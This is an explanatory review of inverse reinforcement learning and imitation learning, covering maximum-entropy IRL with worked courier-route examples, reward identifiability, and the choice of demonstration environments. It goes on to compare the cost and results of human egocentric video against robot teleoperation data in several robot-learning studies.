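A car trained to copy a driver needs to be shown how to get back on the road if it strays onto the verge. A learner that infers a reward may not need that demonstration if it has a simulator to practise in. It can run its own policy, find that it spends time on the verge while the recorded driver never does, and lower the reward for being there. Trial and error in the simulator then teaches the car to steer back, without any new recordings. However, a reward learner also needs recordings of people in situations different enough to reveal what they care about, which a copier may not need.

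### Matching the expert's averages

Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008, shows how the comparison works. An engineer lists *features* of a trajectory that might matter, such as the kilometres a courier rides and the lawns she crosses. The reward of a route is a weighted sum of its features:

reward = w₁ × kilometres + w₂ × lawns crossed

The probability of each route follows the choice model from the first section, with β absorbed into the weights, but the method derives this model differently. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce the courier's average distance and average number of lawns. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that the method picks the most random of these, so it assumes nothing else about her. That distribution has the choice model's exponential form.

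To find the weights, the learner starts with a guess and repeatedly applies this update to each one:

new weight = old weight + step size × (average feature in the demonstrations − average feature under the current weights)

Suppose that in 100 deliveries, the courier took the short route across the lawn (A) 24 times, the 4-kilometre route (B) 67 times and the 6-kilometre route (C) 9 times. The learner starts with weights of −1 for distance and 0 for the other feature, which would mean she cares only about distance, and uses a step size of 0.1.

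| Feature | Average in her deliveries | Average under the current weights | Difference | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilometres | 3.70 | 2.30 | +1.40 | −0.86 |
| Lawns crossed | 0.24 | 0.87 | −0.63 | −0.06 |

Under the current weights, a courier would ride too little and cross the lawn too often, so both weights change. This step makes distance seem less important to her than it is, but later steps correct that, because a courier who hardly minded distance would take route C more often. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, which the learner maximises, is concave, so the learner can't get stuck on a lower peak. Here the weights settle at about −1.0 per kilometre and −3.0 per lawn.

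A policy that matches the courier's two averages earns the same average reward as she does, even if the learned weights are wrong. If her true reward is −1 per kilometre and −3 per lawn, both earn an average of −3.70 − 0.72, or −4.42. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this argument for any reward that is a weighted sum of the listed features. The argument fails if the courier also cares about something that the engineer left out.

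The original formula wrongly treats chance outcomes, such as a level crossing happening to be open, as part of what the courier chose. Maximum *causal* entropy IRL avoids this by modelling each action as a choice made knowing only what has happened so far.

### What practice replaces

To fill in the third column of the table, the learner must predict what someone with the current weights would do. With three routes, it can calculate this from a list. Nobody can list every way to drive a car for 100 seconds, so the learner trains a policy on the current reward, runs it, and measures the features of the resulting trajectories. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* notes that the method needs this kind of sampling, or a learned model, when nobody has specified how the environment responds to actions.

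The cloned car in the previous section spent an average of 4.9 seconds of each 100-second drive on the verge, and the driver spent none. If time on the verge is a feature, the update lowers its weight, and the next policy trains on a reward that penalises the verge, without anyone having to label states there.

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) compares what a learner gains from recordings, from practice and from asking the expert. It describes imitation as a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the scoring function that best distinguishes the policy from the expert. In the table, ε is the average difference per step that the opponent can still find when training stops, H is the number of steps, and μ is the recoverability. The bounds omit constants.

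| What the learner has | What it compares | Bound on the lost reward |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | Its actions with the expert's, in states the expert reached | ε × H² |
| Recordings and practice | Its own trajectories with the expert's | ε × H |
| Practice and answers from the expert | Its actions with the expert's, in states the learner reached | ε × μ × H |

One of their examples shows where the extra factor of H comes from when a single mistake is permanent. Suppose a robot walks along a cliff for 100 steps and earns 1 for each step it stays on the path. A cloned policy steps off at the start with probability 0.1 and otherwise acts perfectly. It errs in only one of the 100 states the expert reached, and only a tenth of the time there, so its average error over those states is 0.001. But it loses about 10 units of reward on average, which is 0.001 × 100².

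A learner that compares trajectories measures that its robot spends about a tenth of the time at the bottom of the cliff, an average difference of 0.1. Reducing this difference to 0.001 means making the robot fall a hundred times less often, which leaves a loss of only about 0.1. Foster and colleagues' better bound for cloning doesn't contradict this, because they count demonstrations, whereas Swamy and colleagues hold ε fixed.

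With recordings and practice, the learner therefore gets a bound that grows in proportion to the task's length, H, without asking the expert anything. But Swamy and colleagues prove that even with practice, if the expert can't recover from a mistake, a fixed rate of wrong actions can reduce total reward by an amount that grows with H². The policy has to err less often as the task gets longer, whatever kind of feedback it learns from.

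In tests on simulated robots, behaviour cloning performed well when it had enough demonstrations. On HalfCheetah, AdRIL, a method that compares trajectories, produced a strong policy from far fewer demonstrations. These tests measured how well the policies performed, so they don't show that AdRIL's scoring function would be a good reward elsewhere.

### What practice costs

To practise, the learner needs an accurate simulator or the real world. If the simulated grass has more grip than real grass, the car will learn a way back to the road that fails when the grass is wet. If the car practises on a real road, it will drive onto the verge, so practice can save the expert's time without removing the danger.

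Practice also requires much more computation because, as Swamy and colleagues point out, a learner that compares trajectories must consider how each action affects everything that follows. At ten junctions with three exits each, a cloned policy has 3 × 10, or 30, options. If every exit leads somewhere different, a learner that optimises whole routes has 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Real algorithms don't try every route, but the search is still harder.

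The learned reward also has to be correct in situations the data don't cover. Practice tests it only in the states the learner reaches while practising. If every verge in the simulator is green, the learned reward may penalise green ground when it should penalise leaving the road, and the car may then drive onto a gravel verge. A learner with only stored trajectories can't test the reward even this much, so it faces the extrapolation problem described in the section on fixed datasets.

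### A hundred similar days or one different day

Practice helps a learner match the expert in a given situation, but several rewards may explain the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides this ambiguity into two kinds. The first comes from adding a constant to every reward or changing the units of reward. Neither change affects behaviour in the paper's setting, so this ambiguity can't be resolved by experiment and doesn't need to be. The second kind exists only because the expert hasn't yet faced a choice that would resolve it.

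They give the example of an agent in a grid that always takes a shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x has value, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller value and the agent passes through it when doing so doesn't make the trip longer. Both explanations fit the agent's choices from every square, so watching it for longer wouldn't help, but moving the walls does. In one new layout, the agent's behaviour reveals that y has value. In another, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which indicates the relative value of the two squares.

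We can measure the same effect for the courier. Recall that under reward 1, she cares only about distance, and under reward 2, she also dislikes crossing the lawn. If p is the probability of reward 2, the learner's uncertainty in *bits* is

uncertainty = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit at even odds and 0 bits when the learner is certain. When the lawn is open, the learner can calculate before she sets off what it would learn from each route.

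| Route she takes | Probability, averaged over both rewards | Probability of reward 2 afterwards | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.76 bits |
| B or C | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.61 bits |

The expected uncertainty after one delivery is 0.56 × 0.76 + 0.44 × 0.61 = 0.69 bits, so the expected gain is 0.31 bits. If a fence closes the lawn, the learner gains no information about the lawn and stays at even odds, as the first section showed. This is true even after a hundred deliveries, so one delivery with the fence removed is more informative than a hundred with it in place.

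A researcher could also build a better test, in which the direct route crosses two lawns and is 3 kilometres shorter than the only other route. The courier would take the direct route with probability 0.95 under reward 1 and 0.05 under reward 2, so one delivery would provide 0.72 bits of information.

Amin and Singh prove that few experiments are enough if the researcher can change the environment at will. Their procedure first finds the best and worst states with a knockout tournament, in which the agent chooses between pairs of states. It then has the agent choose between staying in a state and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best one otherwise. Changing α until the agent is indifferent reveals the state's value. The researcher can test many states in each experiment, so 64 states would need six experiments to find the best state, six to find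 the worst, and seven to place the others to within a hundredth of the full range.

This result depends on an agent that always acts optimally and a researcher who can observe what it would do in every state. Researchers in real laboratories also can't change the environment so freely. When only a limited set of environments is available, Amin and Singh propose choosing the one that would rule out the most candidate rewards even in its least informative outcome. They prove that this needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy. In their tests on 10-by-10 mazes, even the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 for at least one square, where the best square was worth 10.

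Most researchers had not tried to resolve this ambiguity. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) observes that earlier work mostly used one fixed environment, and that even studies with several environments aimed to mimic behaviour in those environments rather than generalise to new tasks. It adds that cooperative IRL does not resolve the ambiguity either, even though the person can actively teach the robot, because the teaching happens in a single environment.

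### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing environments when demonstrations are hard to collect but the setting is easy to change. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily move an object or change its weight, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

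The method measures how informative an environment is by how much the expert's behaviour there would change if the reward changed slightly. If doubling the courier's dislike of lawns wouldn't alter any of her choices on a course, demonstrations on that course contain no information about it. The procedure is as follows:

1. Ask for demonstrations in each available environment in turn, as a warm-up.
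2. Fit a reward to all the demonstrations so far.
3. Use that reward to estimate how much each environment would add to what the learner already knows, giving most weight to whatever it knows least about.
4. Ask for a demonstration in the environment that would add the most, then return to step 2.

Villin and colleagues prove that, after a long enough warm-up, the worst loss of reward in any available environment falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The bound on this loss depends on how many independent aspects of the reward the environments can reveal, but not on the number of environments. Suppose a laboratory has 100 test courses, most of them redundant, and the reward has five unknown weights. The bound grows with the number of courses (100) if the laboratory takes them in turn, but with the number of weights (5) if it chooses among them.

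Environments outside the set have an additional error, which comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. More demonstrations in the same environments can't reduce this error. If every course is flat, no choice among them will show how much the courier dislikes hills.

In one experiment, Villin and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations in small artificial environments and tested the resulting policies in 1,000 new ones. One training set contained environments that all differed from each other to a similar degree, while the other mixed near-duplicates with unusual environments. The figures are the worst loss of reward, multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

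| What the learner did | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Learned a reward, choosing environments from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Learned a reward, choosing after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Learned a reward, taking environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Learned a reward in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Cloned the expert in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With data from a single environment, a learned reward transferred worse than a cloned policy. The usual argument that rewards transfer better than policies therefore depends on having varied demonstrations. Taking the environments in turn provided most of the benefit in the evenly varied set, while choosing them carefully mattered more in the other set.

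The method did best without the warm-up that the proof requires. In a test with 100 random mazes, it needed 20 demonstrations when it chose the mazes from the start, while taking the mazes in turn needed 100 to reach the same result. The method often chose mazes with unreachable goals. In those mazes the simulated expert wandered at random, which revealed that all the squares it could reach were equally good. A person in an impossible maze would be more likely to stop and complain, so these figures don't show how many human demonstrations the method would save.

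Another version of the method chooses the whole sequence of environments before any demonstrations. It calculates how informative each environment would be if the expert acted at random, so it needs no data from the real expert. A laboratory could give an operator the full list of courses and record every demonstration in a single session. Similarly, the calculation for the courier's lawn required only a map and two candidate rewards. A learner can therefore get demonstrations in well-chosen situations without interacting live with the expert.

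The resulting guarantee is much weaker. The bound still doesn't depend on the number of environments, but it includes a factor that grows exponentially with a quantity tied to the length of the task and the size of the reward. With the settings from Villin and colleagues' experiments, the exponent is 404,000. The theorem therefore describes how the error eventually shrinks, but gives no useful estimate of how many demonstrations a laboratory would need.

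### Learning from people who don't choose the best option

All these methods assume a model of how the demonstrator chooses. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the usual model of random lapses with a limit on how badly each person performs. For demonstrator k, the limit is

best possible reward − demonstrator k's reward ≤ εₖ

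The learner keeps every reward function that satisfies this condition for all the demonstrators. Each new demonstrator either shrinks this set or leaves it unchanged.

In a simplified example, a learner can work out the best route from two couriers who don't take it. Suppose the learner knows that the penalty for each kilometre is 1 but doesn't know the penalty p for crossing the lawn. One courier always takes the needlessly long route C, and her employer says she is at most 2 worse than the best courier. If p were below 2, route A would beat C by more than 2, so p must be at least 2. The other courier always takes A and is at most 1 worse than the best. If p were above 3, route B would beat A by more than 1, so p must be at most 3. For every p from 2 to 3, B is the best route or ties for best, although neither courier ever took it.

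Kim and colleagues prove two general results of this kind. The first is that the remaining rewards are nearly right if some mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour is close to optimal and their limits are small. The second is that the remaining rewards can be nearly right even when nobody is close to optimal, if for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's limit is tight enough to rule it out. Unskilled demonstrators can therefore be useful to a reward learner if they make different kinds of mistakes and someone knows roughly how far from optimal they are.

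That knowledge is extra data and may be hard to obtain. If the employer says the first courier is at most 4 worse than the best, the learner can rule out nothing from her deliveries. If the employer says the second is at most 0.5 worse, the learner concludes p is at most 2.5 and excludes a true value of 3. Kim and colleagues assume that the limits never exclude the correct rewards. But the limits are in units of reward, so the employer needs some idea of the reward to state them.

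Kim and colleagues compared their method with a version of maximum-entropy IRL that uses a different β for each demonstrator, and with a ranking method similar to T-REX. They constructed datasets for which their own bound was arbitrarily close to zero, while each of the other methods kept an error of at least a fixed size. These other methods choose the reward that makes the data most probable, so they can assign a high reward to actions that are merely common. The constructed cases prove that this can happen, but not that it happens often.

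### When the model of the person is wrong

As the first section showed, omitting a fence from the learner's model can make a courier appear to dislike lawns. Suppose she cares only about distance, and the fence closes the lawn on half the days. Overall, she takes route A 43 per cent of the time, B 50 per cent and C 7 per cent. Maximum-entropy IRL matches these figures with weights of −1 per kilometre and −2.1 per lawn. More deliveries under the same conditions would leave the lawn weight at −2.1, although its true value is zero.

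Villin and colleagues analyse a milder kind of error, in which the person acts as if they had a slightly different reward. For example, the person may be a little mistaken about the task, or more or less consistent than the learner assumes. The learned reward then transfers about as well as the person's own behaviour does, apart from the usual error from limited data. Collecting more demonstrations does not remove the error that comes from the person.

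If only the assumed consistency is wrong, the bound on this lasting error grows with the square of the mismatch, so it is 25 times as large for a 50 per cent mismatch as for a 10 per cent one. In the courier example, a learner that assumes β is 1 when it is 0.5 will infer −0.5 per kilometre and −1.5 per lawn. A robot that always takes the best route will still choose correctly, because both weights have halved. But if engineers add a penalty for battery wear, the robot will give it twice as much importance as they intended.

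This analysis requires a single nearby reward to explain the person's behaviour in every environment. A courier who knows the shortcuts in one district but not in another doesn't meet this requirement. Recording her in more places may help the learner detect the problem, since no single reward will fit well, but a learner that keeps the same model will also have more behaviour to misinterpret.

### Written demonstrations and practice in text

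Practice is unusually easy for a language model writing an answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the environment adds that token to the text. The developer therefore has a perfect simulator without extra work and lacks only the reward. This advantage disappears when the model searches the web or talks to a customer, because the next state then depends on something the developer can't simulate exactly.

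Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to train a model on written demonstrations, is behaviour cloning. When the model generates text on its own, it continues from its earlier output, which may contain a mistake that no contractor would have made. An IRL method has the model generate complete answers to the same prompts. As in the courier example, it raises the reward for what is more common in the contractors' answers and lowers it for what is more common in the model's, but the reward is a neural network instead of two weights. It then trains the model on that reward and repeats the process.

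Sun and van der Schaar note that learners that can't practise may be unable to improve on the demonstrations. Practice removes that restriction, but the learned reward may still favour an incidental feature such as length, as with the stored responses described earlier. IRL also can't recover the sources a contractor consulted, because it learns from the same finished text as supervised fine-tuning.

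Kim and colleagues tested their method on a small grid and on language-model fine-tuning, and report that it outperformed the baselines in both. To measure what learning a reward adds to supervised fine-tuning, researchers would need to give both methods the same starting model and the same written answers. They would also need to report how much computation the reward learner uses to generate its extra answers, since those answers take the place of human corrections.

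Developers can choose the prompts that contractors answer. If every prompt has a well-known answer, the demonstrations don't show whether the contractors would rather guess or admit that they don't know. A few prompts that nobody can answer would show this, and developers can write them before any contractor starts work.

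## How do human recordings and live robot demonstrations compare in cost and results?

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) report in *HumanEgo* that a person wearing a camera needs about 40 seconds to demonstrate a short household task, while an experienced operator needs about a minute to do it through a robot. The two methods also require different numbers of people and machines, and the recordings need different amounts of work afterwards, so researchers have to decide what to hold equal when they compare them. If they match recording time, the faster method supplies more examples. If they match the number of video frames used to train the policy, the comparison leaves out the resources needed to collect those frames. Matching person-hours accounts for everyone's working time but not for equipment. Matching total cost accounts for both, but the result depends on local wages and on how often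 the laboratory uses its robot.

### The price of 150 demonstrations

Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *EgoLoAF*, recorded the time and labor of data collection in unusual detail. They trained a humanoid robot on four tasks: putting a pack of tissues in a box, putting a pack in a low bin, moving two soft toys to a tray, and carrying tissues to a cabinet and shutting its doors. For each task they used 150 demonstrations by people with a phone strapped to the chest, and teleoperated demonstrations with the same total number of training frames. Recording the video took one person, and teleoperation took two. The times below include setup, failed attempts and resets.

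| Task | Video, minutes | Teleoperation, minutes | Ratio of minutes | Ratio of person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 30 | 35 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Bin | 37.5 | 60 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Toys | 42.5 | 55 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Cabinet | 62.5 | 250 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

The last column averages 4.03, the efficiency gain that Zeng and colleagues report in their abstract. Half of it comes from staffing, since the average would be 2.0 if one person could run the robot and reset the scene in the same time. The cabinet task also raises the average, because someone has to return the robot to its starting place after every attempt. Without that task, the average is 2.7.

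These hours exclude annotation and review after collection, and including that time could reverse the ranking on the box task. Suppose someone spends 20 seconds on each of the 150 human recordings, checking that the software tracked the hands correctly. That would add 50 minutes to the human total, while the robot recordings would need no such check because the robot logs its own joints.

| Unit, for the box task | Video | Teleoperation | Cheaper |
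|---|---|---|---|
| Training frames | Equal | Equal | Neither |
| Minutes on the clock | 30 | 35 | Video |
| Person-minutes | 30 | 70 | Video |
| Person-minutes with checks | 80 | 70 | Teleoperation |

On the cabinet task the same checks would make little difference, since teleoperation took 500 person-minutes and video 62.5.

Discarded footage adds to the cost too. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) started with about 104,000 hours of egocentric video and kept 50,000. Their filters removed stretches in which the hands were out of view, the estimated motion jumped, or nobody was doing anything. Retargeting the remaining hand movements takes computing time and engineers to build the software, though the same software can be used for later recordings.

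The extra cost of teleoperation is mostly hardware. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of ALOHA, a low-cost teleoperation station, at about $20,000. That works out to $10 an hour if a laboratory uses the station for 2,000 hours, or $200 an hour if it uses it for 100.

### Thirty minutes of video or thirty minutes on the robot

For each of four tasks, Wang and colleagues collected 30 minutes of video from a person wearing camera glasses and 30 minutes of teleoperation. The robot had to put a croissant on a plate, restack three cups, pull out a tap's spray head and water some flowers, and turn a crank three times. Their software erased the person's arm from the video, drew a gripper in its place, and calculated where each hand was relative to each object.

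Policies trained on the video succeeded in 92.5 per cent of trials on average, with 40 trials per task, compared with 51.2 per cent for policies trained on teleoperation. With only 15 minutes of video, the success rate was still 75 per cent.

However, the two sets of policies also used different learning methods. Wang and colleagues trained the video policies with a method they had designed themselves, and the teleoperation policies with ACT, a standard imitation method. On the croissant task, they separated the effect of the data from that of the method by training their own method on both kinds of data. Its success rate was 95 per cent with video and 65 per cent with teleoperation, compared with 52.5 per cent for ACT with teleoperation. So 30 of the 42.5 percentage points between the original policies came from the data and the rest from the method. They report no such check for the other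 three tasks.

The number of demonstrations on each side is less clear. Forty-five human demonstrations of 40 seconds each fill the half-hour exactly, leaving no time to put the croissant back between them. At the stated 60 to 70 seconds each, teleoperation would yield 26 to 30 in the same time, but the paper's appendix lists about 45 for the robot as well. Either the robot data contained fewer demonstrations than the appendix lists, or it took longer than 30 minutes to record.

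Wang and colleagues attribute video's advantage to smoother movement, less idle time and more variety in object positions and hand movements. Operators can't do much about the slowness of a teleoperated arm, but they could be told to vary the croissant's position, so some of the difference may come from how people collected the data and not from the robot.

They then mixed the two sources on the croissant task, keeping the total at 30 minutes.

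| Share of human video | Success in 40 trials |
|---|---|
| 0% | 65% |
| 25% | 72.5% |
| 50% | 77.5% |
| 75% | 90% |
| 100% | 95% |

They conclude from this that anyone using their system "should not invest in robot teleoperation at all". The overall trend is convincing for this task, but the last step is a difference of two successes in 40 trials, too small to show that a little teleoperation does harm. The result also depends on the glasses, which track the hands with two cameras. When Wang and colleagues used software that tracks hands from a single camera, success fell from 95 per cent to at most 45 per cent.

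### A near-tie with unequal inputs

Zeng and colleagues scored their humanoid out of 100, with partial credit for each stage of a task. Policies trained on human video averaged 73.1 and policies trained on teleoperation averaged 74.4, with the video taking a quarter of the labour. The comparison is uneven because only the video-trained policies received an extra input, the current position of each hand relative to the object. Zeng and colleagues also trained video policies without this input and teleoperation policies with it.

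| Training data | Without the extra input | With the extra input |
|---|---|---|
| Human video | 53.2 | 73.1 |
| Teleoperation | 74.4 | 86.3 |

With the same inputs, teleoperation was ahead of human video by 21 points in one comparison and 13 in the other. A frame of robot data was therefore more useful than a frame of human video, but it took several times as much work to collect. The comparisons don't show which source gives better results for the same number of person-hours, because Zeng and colleagues didn't train a policy on either about a quarter of the teleoperated data or four times as much video.

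This result is hard to reconcile with the croissant task. Wang and colleagues also had roughly equal frame counts, since they recorded both sources at 30 frames a second for 30 minutes, but they got better results from video. The difference may come from the robots, because a thumb and forefinger translate easily into a two-fingered gripper on a fixed arm, whereas a humanoid has to turn, squat and keep its balance with a body quite unlike the demonstrator's. Another possible reason is that Zeng and colleagues started from π0.5, a model already trained on a lot of robot data, which may therefore make better use of more of it. Neither team tested these explanations, and each was testing a system it had built.

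### When robot corrections are still worth the money

The advice to collect no teleoperation seems to contradict the Pixel-UMI experiments, in which corrections on the robot greatly improved box folding and jacket hanging, but the tasks make different demands. A croissant can land anywhere on the plate, and a gripper that only opens or closes can hold it. Folding a cardboard tab takes the right pressure, which hand-position recordings don't capture.

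Wang and colleagues' policy succeeded 95 per cent of the time at watering flowers, which they describe as a contact-rich task, so contact alone doesn't prevent success. The robot only had to pull the spray head down about 15 centimetres and push the tap's handle a few centimetres to one side, so small errors did little harm. They report that learning from a few demonstrations stops improving at a precision of about 1 centimetre, and they expect finer contact work to need reinforcement learning or practice in a simulator. Their software also treats a gripped object as never slipping.

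The kind of teleoperation also matters. In the mixing experiment, operators performed the task but spent no time correcting a policy's mistakes. Karli and Fitzgerald's results suggest that demonstrations starting where a policy is uncertain can be more useful. The advice therefore applies to the first batch of data for a forgiving task, and the experiment gives no reason to avoid corrections later.

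Corrections also take human time, like the queries in the earlier analysis, but the time saved by using video could go toward some of them. On the box task, video saved 40 person-minutes, enough for two people to spend 20 minutes correcting the robot. Neither Wang's team nor Zeng's tested dividing the time this way.

### Thousands of hours before the first robot demonstration

In both studies, human video was the only task data the team added. Developers can also use video for *pretraining*, in which a model learns from a large general collection before it learns particular tasks from robot demonstrations. The video then doesn't have to show the robot's tasks, and the demonstrations can correct for differences between human and robot bodies.

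In HumanScale, Ma and colleagues pretrained one model on 5,000 hours of first-person video from the internet and an identical model on 5,000 hours of teleoperated robot recordings. Both models predict the next stretch of video and the next actions. The researchers trained each model further on 1,500 robot demonstrations covering 15 tasks, then measured how far its predicted actions were from the actions in other robot recordings.

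| Pretraining, 5,000 hours | Prediction error, the 15 trained tasks | Prediction error, 25 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |
| Robot recordings | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |

Training on human video and training on robot data gave similar errors on familiar tasks, but on new tasks the error was about 20 per cent lower after training on video. More robot data hardly reduced the error on new tasks, which stayed near 0.025 at every scale. With only 100 hours of video, the error was already 0.0234.

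Equal hours again gave unequal numbers of examples. A hundred hours held about 45,000 human trajectories but only 8,000 robot ones, because teleoperation is slow and includes long pauses. Ma and colleagues also made sure that the robot recordings used for pretraining contained none of the test tasks, but they describe no similar filter for the human video, which may well show people doing much the same things. Such breadth is an advantage of internet video, but any overlap would make the test on "new" tasks easier for the model pretrained on it.

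Prediction error is also only a rough guide to whether a robot will complete a task. In Ma and colleagues' trials on a real robot, the model pretrained on video succeeded 92.5 per cent of the time with familiar objects and 90 per cent with unfamiliar ones. The comparison model, which had no robot or egocentric pretraining, scored 40 per cent and zero. The paper's abstract presents these differences of 52.5 and 90 percentage points next to its claim about equal amounts of data, but the trials did not include a model pretrained on robot recordings.

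Open-HumanWAM, from largely the same team, partly fills this gap by measuring task success in a simulator. Ma and colleagues pretrained models on 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 hours of either source, then gave each model 50 robot demonstrations per task on 50 two-armed tasks. They tested the policies in the original scene, with new backgrounds, and with broader changes that included lighting and table height.

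At 100 hours, video was 2.2 points ahead in the original scene, but robot data had a small lead in both changed settings. From 500 hours upwards, video led in all three settings. At 5,000 hours, it led by 52.3 to 45.6 per cent with new backgrounds and by 27.6 to 22.4 per cent with everything varied. A thousand hours of video scored higher than 5,000 hours of robot data in every setting. Each figure comes from the best of several saved versions of the model, which inflates the results for both sources.

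The human recordings in this comparison came with tracked hand movements, so it doesn't compare robot data with raw video. In a separate test with 1,000 hours of video, models that learned only to predict the pictures succeeded 13.0 per cent of the time with new backgrounds. Adding hand movements for about half the footage raised this to 34.8 per cent. The cost of pretraining should therefore include hand tracking.

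With new backgrounds, a model pretrained on 5,000 hours of egocentric video did better after 5 demonstrations per task than a model without egocentric pretraining did after 50. Over 50 tasks, that saves 2,250 demonstrations, or about 38 hours of teleoperation if each takes a minute. This is too little to justify recording 5,000 hours of video for one robot, but pretraining makes sense when the video already exists or when many laboratories share the resulting model. Pretraining saved fewer demonstrations in the original scene, where the success rate was 50.1 per cent with pretraining and 10 demonstrations, compared with 69.5 per cent without it and 50 demonstrations.

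Developers who already have robot data can add human video to it. Ma and colleagues added 45,900 hours of human data to 14,600 hours of robot data, and average success on 20 real tasks rose from 20.0 to 30.5 per cent without any further training on those tasks. This shows that human video was still useful alongside a large robot collection, but because the total data roughly quadrupled, it doesn't show whether more robot data would have done better. EgoMimic, an earlier system, also trained on both kinds of data, but Wang and colleagues object that methods like it still need robot demonstrations for every new task.

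### Staged video and ordinary work

Wang's and Zeng's teams recorded staged demonstrations rather than ordinary work. Such video is cheap partly because it shows little besides the chosen task. Their results don't show how useful half an hour of video from a tailor's ordinary shift would be. HumanScale uses internet video, which is closer to ordinary activity, but only for pretraining.

Collections of recordings of ordinary work are growing. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,124 hours recorded by 12,227 people who wore a phone on their heads while doing their own jobs, from bricklaying to watch repair. Hub Labs, the company behind the collection, named the task for each recording but didn't script it. By comparison, the 50 people who collected DROID, a well-known set of robot demonstrations, took 12 months to record 350 hours in 564 scenes.

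Collecting this much variety with robots would be very expensive. Amirian and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which policies generalised better as the number of training environments and objects grew, while extra demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping. But they have not yet published tests of policies trained on their own collection, and their footage comes from a single phone camera, which was the weak point in Wang and colleagues' hand-tracking test. The company also had to remove children, other people's faces and private documents from the footage, which is mostly unnecessary with staged recordings.

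### Missing evidence on learned rewards

Wang's team, Zeng's team and both of Ma's studies measured trained policies, either by how often a robot succeeded or by how well a model predicted actions. None of them inferred a reward from each of the two sources and tested which reward was better. Researchers could test this by spending the same number of person-hours on each source, fitting a reward to each, and checking how well each reward ranks behaviour that neither source contains. They could then train agents on each reward in a changed environment, with a constant reward as a control.

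The costs would also differ. A method like VIP doesn't need recovered actions, so it could do without the hand tracking that a cloned policy needs. But someone would have to mark where each task ended, and perhaps note which rules the person was following. Zeng and colleagues' factor of 4.03 doesn't include that work, so it can't be used to estimate how much cheaper human video would be for learning a reward.
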